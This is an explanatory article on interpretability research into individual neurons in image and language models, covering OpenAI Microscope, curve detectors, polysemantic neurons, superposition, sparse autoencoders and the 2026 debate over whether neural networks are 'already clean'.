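Olah and colleagues considered the first two arguments quite strong on their own. If they were right, a Microscope page was often enough to identify a neuron. The previous section's evidence on misleading visualizations is a reason for more caution, as is the team's own work on curve detector 3b:379.

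Neuron 3b:379 responds to curves, but many of the photographs that excite it most show clocks, so a visitor could easily have mistaken it for a clock detector. To find out what it responds to at other strengths, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing the activations. The labels matched the activations well. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and the strong responses that a page of top examples would show are very rare.

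The team also weighted each activation by its size, reasoning that strong activations affect later layers more than weak ones. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output, which is less impressive than the pictures suggest. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They had some evidence for this, because when they traced which earlier neurons had made the neuron fire, they found that many of the "unrelated" images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

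Drawn curves were a cleaner test because the team could choose the angle and radius exactly. The best of them raised the neurons' activations up to 24 standard deviations above average. But very small changes in a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the detectors are more fragile than they appear in a gallery of neat curves.

Arguments 5 and 6 depend on the pictures more than they seem to. The weights show that a curve detector takes input from earlier, simpler curve detectors, with positive weights laid out along a curve and negative ones for the opposite angle. But this interpretation holds only if the labels on the earlier neurons are right, and those labels come partly from feature visualizations. A shared error in the pictures could affect several arguments at once.

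Argument 7 doesn't have this weakness to the same degree. Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared these detectors with the originals on drawn curves and found that they responded in roughly the same way across a range of angles and radii. If the team had misunderstood how the network detects curves, its own version would probably not have worked so well, though the two may still respond differently to some photographs.

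Olah and colleagues acknowledged that even all seven arguments together don't rule out a rare second cause that makes a curve detector fire. The team had expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. They had grasped the basics at first glance, though, and the later work mostly confirmed and refined them.

### The same detectors in other networks

*Zoom In* presented curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The team had also seen such low-level features in networks trained on Places, a dataset of scene images, instead of ImageNet.

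Olah and colleagues nevertheless called this evidence "anecdotal", because they had compared only a couple of simple features and had not studied the question systematically. Earlier researchers had found that neurons in different networks can have closely correlated activations, but correlated neurons can still detect different features. A fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, would fire for many of the same photographs. A proper test would establish what several features are, then show that those same features occur in many networks, and finally show that similar weights connect them.

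Microscope's pictures could help with the second step at most. Two neurons whose pages both show curves are good candidates for a match, but they might respond differently to weaker curves, or the network might use them for different purposes.

The 2021 article went further for one family of neurons, high-low frequency detectors. Schubert and colleagues found them in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network's layers, close to their position in InceptionV1. They also examined weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 and again found one component for fine texture and one for smooth, in nearly symmetric arrangements. Matching weights are much better evidence than similar pictures, because the networks could have produced the same detector in different ways. But this evidence concerns a simple feature in convolutional networks trained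 on photographs, and it does little to show whether networks share neurons for cars or dogs.

How strongly universality held would affect how useful a site like Microscope could be. Olah and colleagues thought that if it held strongly, researchers might compile a "periodic table" of visual features that applied across many networks. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to study a few important networks separately and hope that these did not change every year.

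### Neurons for Spider-Man and piggy banks

The CLIP study of March 2021 applied the same methods to a very different network. While Petrov was generating dataset examples on a large scale, he and Goh found a neuron that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and images of the word "spider". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* calls such neurons multimodal, after neurons in the human brain that respond to photographs, drawings and the written name of a particular person. For comparison, the team chose a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people's faces but does not respond significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

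Goh and his co-authors found neurons for emotions, regions of the world, holidays, brands and famous people. To estimate how many neurons were interpretable, they again relied on their own judgement. Of the 50 they checked from the last convolutional layer, they judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each of them clear, and the team could not interpret the other 6%.

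One picture often could not represent a neuron that responds to many different kinds of images, so Goh developed a variant of feature visualization that steers the picture toward a theme, such as faces or text. The method first trains a classifier to recognize the theme from example images, then adjusts the picture so that it both activates the neuron and fits the theme. For an emotion neuron, for instance, the face version shows the matching expression.

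Microscope had a larger role in publishing this study than in *Zoom In*. The article discussed only three families in detail (people, emotions and regions) and invited readers to explore the others on the site. OpenAI provided pages for all of RN50x4's neurons and released the weights of RN50x4 and RN101. Readers could therefore check neurons that the team had not selected, and those able to program could run the networks themselves.

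A neuron for Africa shows why that might be necessary. It responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". The team labelled more than 400 images that activated it to different degrees. The strongest activations were for flags, country names and other national symbols, but medium activations, which are much more common, were mostly for people's ethnicity. Someone who saw only the top examples would think it was a harmless geography neuron and miss the responses most relevant to bias.

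In another case, looking at neurons led to a prediction about the whole network. The team noticed that a neuron for piggy banks also responded to dollar signs, and that one for waste containers responded to the word "trash". They then ran a test that did not depend on anyone's interpretation of a picture, putting such text in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. CLIP classified 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers when the text was "trash", and 36.4% as piggy banks when it was dollar signs.

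Microscope had no page for some of what CLIP had learned. OpenAI reported that the network could often identify a photograph as being from San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but the team looked for a San Francisco neuron and could not find one. They suspected the information was spread over a combination of neurons.

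## What have later researchers made of the same neurons?

Researchers outside OpenAI could study the neurons in Microscope without using it, because InceptionV1 and the software for visualizing its neurons were both public. Borowski and colleagues made their own pictures with Lucid. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) returned to the five early layers that the Circuits team had catalogued, using Lucent, a version of Lucid for the PyTorch framework. Gorton identified each neuron by its layer and number, as in Microscope, so readers could compare the new findings with the team's labels.

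This only works if everyone uses the same network. Four years after OpenAI joked about the five versions of InceptionV1, Gorton checked Lucent's copy against the original and found small differences in a step that rescales activations. These differences significantly changed the network's behaviour, so Gorton had to correct them.

### A neuron for cats and cars

Neuron 4e:55 became the standard example of a neuron with no single meaning. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues reported that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its feature visualizations showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The team considered whether these had something in common and concluded that they did not.

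The team called such neurons "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated inputs. These neurons were a serious problem for the plan to read circuits from weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can study separately. Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could either "unfold" a network into neurons with one meaning each or train networks without polysemantic neurons.

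### Cars among the dog neurons

*Zoom In* also proposed a reason why a network would learn such neurons. Layer 4c of InceptionV1 has the car detector that responds to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues expected to find another car detector in the next layer, but the car feature seemed to be spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Since the network had already separated cars from dogs, they thought there was a reason it mixed them again. They called this superposition and suggested it let the network hold more features than it had neurons.

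A toy example shows how this could work. Suppose neuron A fires at 4 for spaniels and neuron B fires at 4 for terriers, while a car makes both fire at 3. Three neurons in the next layer could then recover all three features from only two neurons. A car reader computes A + B − 4, a spaniel reader computes A − B and a terrier reader computes B − A, with negative results becoming zero:

| Picture | A | B | Car reader | Spaniel reader | Terrier reader |
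|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Terrier | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Car | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Spaniel and terrier | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the next layer responds to a spaniel next to a terrier as it would to a car, so the arrangement works only if such combinations are rare. Olah and colleagues made a similar point about cars and dogs.

A layer with n neurons has only n directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, so that features along them do not interfere. But the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a larger layer could represent many more features if the network tolerates a little interference.

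### Splitting neurons with a second model

If superposition is common, researchers need a way to recover the features from the neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that tries to do this. It rewrites a layer's activations, x, as a sum of patterns:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, each f is the strength of that pattern for the current input, and b is a constant. Training rewards the model for reproducing x accurately and penalizes large values of f, so most f values end up at zero.

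In the toy example, the car's activations are (3, 3). The model could represent them as 0.75 of the spaniel pattern (4, 0) plus 0.75 of the terrier pattern (0, 4), with strengths that add up to 1.5. Or it could learn a car pattern, (3, 3), and use it at strength 1. The penalty is smaller with the car pattern, so the model ends up with three features for two neurons.

Gorton trained such models, with two to eight times as many features as neurons, on activations from ImageNet photographs. To avoid judging a feature only by the images that activate it most, Gorton sampled photographs from ten equal intervals between zero and the feature's highest activation.

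Gorton's model split several puzzling neurons into simpler features. Neuron 376 in layer 3b responds to boundaries, but more strongly to those with fur on one side. The model split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-boundary detector at the same angle. The Circuits team had been unable to categorize neuron 44 in an earlier layer. Gorton's model split it into features for brightness gradients at different angles, colour contrast and complex striped patterns.

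Gorton also found curve detectors that the Circuits team had missed. The team had reported that its curve detectors together covered every angle, but Gorton repeated the test with drawn curves and found gaps. Some of the new features responded to curves at the missing angles. None of these features corresponds to a single neuron, so a visitor to Microscope could not have found them by browsing.

The most striking case was a "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves at two very different angles. (Gorton's paper gives its number as both 359 and 349; a link to the neuron's page would have shown which is correct.) The model split it into a left curve, a right curve and another double curve. Gorton suspected that the remaining double curve was a failure of the method and trained two more models with heavier penalties. As the penalty rose, the double curve's highest activation fell and the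 two single curves' highest activations rose.

Gorton described the work as a very early report and did not try to show systematically that most neurons split this well. More fundamentally, InceptionV1 itself may not use the new features. In the toy example, the penalty favours a car pattern even if no later neuron computes A + B − 4. To show that a feature matters to the network, researchers would also need to find the later neurons that use it.

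### A V shape and a forward-facing object

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, rejected both of its famous examples in October 2026. By then he worked at Goodfire, a startup that studies the inside of AI models. He wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), a long essay labelled "a working hypothesis", that he and others had misread the evidence for superposition.

The Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) described Nick Cammarata's new account of neuron 4e:55 in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026). According to Cammarata, the neuron detects a V shape. Cat faces and car fronts excite it, but so do the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the V of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels inhibit it.

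He and his colleagues changed the method in two ways. First, they made the optimization follow the route by which real images activate the neuron. Without this constraint, whiskers and fur can appear in a synthetic picture even if they are not what the neuron detects, because ImageNet has so many cats and dogs. Second, they looked at what pushed the neuron's total furthest below zero. InceptionV1 turns negative totals into zero, so later layers never receive this information, but it shows what counts as evidence against the neuron's pattern under its weights.

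The new reading has some advantages. The 2020 team had relied on details in feature visualizations, which Geirhos and colleagues later found good reasons to distrust. A V shape also explains the foxes and the fireboat, which "cat faces, car fronts and cat legs" does not, though how a V explains the cat legs is less obvious. People who look for a common shape in a group of photographs can often find one, so the best test would be to measure the neuron's response to plain Vs, without fur or metal, drawn at different widths and angles. The Circuits team tested its curve detectors in much this way.

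Cammarata and his colleagues traced the car feature's connections and switched some of them off. According to Leiphone, they concluded that the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Many of the dogs in ImageNet fit this description, which would explain why dogs dominated the pictures. A car seen from the front fits it too, and these neurons feed into later circuits that classify both cars and dogs.

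More importantly, superposition requires something in those later layers to recover the hidden feature, as the car reader does in the toy example. Cammarata wrote that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the supposed car combination. He and Olah had found the circuit in 2019. It was the only one of its kind he ever saw, and to his knowledge nobody has published a second.

This is better evidence than a new label for a picture, because other people can check the weights. If he is right, the original example of superposition was a mistake, which removes one of the main reasons for assuming that superposition is common in InceptionV1. It could still occur elsewhere, including in the neurons that Gorton studied.

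### How unrelated things could end up together

Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends to related ones, which may then lead to others. His example is a language model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would think the neuron detected two unrelated patterns.

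The idea is plausible, but with enough steps a person can connect almost any two things, so a chain invented after the fact proves little. Watching the neuron during training is a better test because it shows whether the intermediate steps occurred, and in what order. Cammarata did this with retrained copies of the original InceptionV1 design, following the least understandable neurons he could find. He reported that their responses were spreading to related features in ways that made sense.

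### Retraining InceptionV1

The original InceptionV1 becomes much harder to understand in its later layers. When the OpenAI team first studied it, they found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata now attributes this to problems with the network's architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and to weak tools, which made the neurons look less interpretable than they were.

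To test the architectural explanation, he retrained the network with design improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He kept the number of neurons and the training data the same. In the new version, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for different kinds. Superposition would instead predict that each neuron in a smaller network responds to more unrelated things.

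In a more extreme experiment, according to Leiphone, Cammarata cut layer 3b from its usual 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no shortcut around the layer, so all information had to pass through those 10 neurons. He found all of them understandable. One responded to curves and rings and seemed to combine the work of ten curve detectors for different angles, while two others responded to many kinds of circle.

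These experiments test the theory more directly than any picture of 4e:55 could. They show that a network of InceptionV1's size can learn the task without mixing unrelated features in the neurons of its last layer. But because they use new networks, they do not prove what the neurons in the old one were doing. The evidence from the experiment with 10 neurons also depends on how well the network still worked. If it could no longer tell most objects apart, it may simply have dropped the features that would otherwise have had to share neurons.

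It is also unclear what "easy to interpret" means, since Colin and colleagues found that people who feel sure of a label don't always predict well with it. A figure of 99% would be more convincing if outsiders could use the labels to predict how the neurons respond to new photographs, including ones that activate them only moderately.

### The critics

The essay drew a lot of attention, mostly for what Cammarata wrote about language models. In a preliminary audit of one of them, Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output range) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He cautioned that the numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how far down the range of activations a researcher looks.

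*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports three critical responses to the post. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch and did not think it made the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center worried that the post would mislead the public about how far the field has come, and put researchers' understanding of the leading models at less than 0.01% of what goes on inside them. Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda was interested in the work but did not think it changed the outlook much. He also thought Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

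Potts's point about the evidence is reasonable, and Cammarata partly conceded it by calling the essay a working hypothesis. But the retraining experiments give the hypothesis some support, at least for image networks.

Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. A person could label every neuron in a network and still not know how the neurons work together to produce an answer. The car detector and its parts were a small example of neurons working together. A leading language model has far more neurons than InceptionV1, and working out how they interact is probably most of the work of understanding it.

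In reply, Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far. He said he was not offering a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. He also promised technical results on modern language models.

### Testing neurons in language models

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published on 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which only some groups of neurons, known as experts, work on each piece of text. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.

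The figures for the retrained InceptionV1 need this kind of test. The test still favours strong activations, however, because the descriptions were most precise where the neurons fired most strongly. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Their figure for weak activations came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. The share of neurons that a model needed for each piece of text fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. But the number needed rose, and was about twenty times as high in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Explaining a single prediction therefore means examining more neurons in a larger model, even if each neuron is clear.

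Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of only what makes them fire. In their sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to have two unrelated functions, but its effect is the same in both cases. This supports Cammarata's general point that researchers may have called neurons polysemantic too quickly. It does not settle cases like 4e:55, where the question is whether a neuron represents different things on different occasions.

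Superposition may also depend on the part of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in a language model's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the stream needs more compression and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so this argument does not directly apply to it.

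### Microscope and newer collections

Gorton's work shows that researchers could still make new pictures of InceptionV1's neurons in 2024. However, the Microscope links in the Circuits articles work only while the site is online, and it is unclear whether it still is or whether OpenAI maintains it.

Newer collections mostly cover language models. Like Microscope, the public website Neuronpedia gives each item its own page and link, and shows examples of what activates it. The examples are passages of text, and many of the items are features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Visitors can also test a feature's label by entering their own text and seeing how strongly the feature activates.

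Goodfire released a neuron atlas with the paper by Tigges and colleagues. Like Microscope, the atlas lets readers look up individual neurons. The paper adds written descriptions, which the researchers tested by using them to make predictions.

Cammarata has also put his retrained InceptionV1 online to browse. It is the closest of these to Microscope's original subject, but it cannot replace the old pages because its neurons are generally unrelated to the original neurons with the same numbers, such as 4e:55, which seemed to respond to cats and cars.
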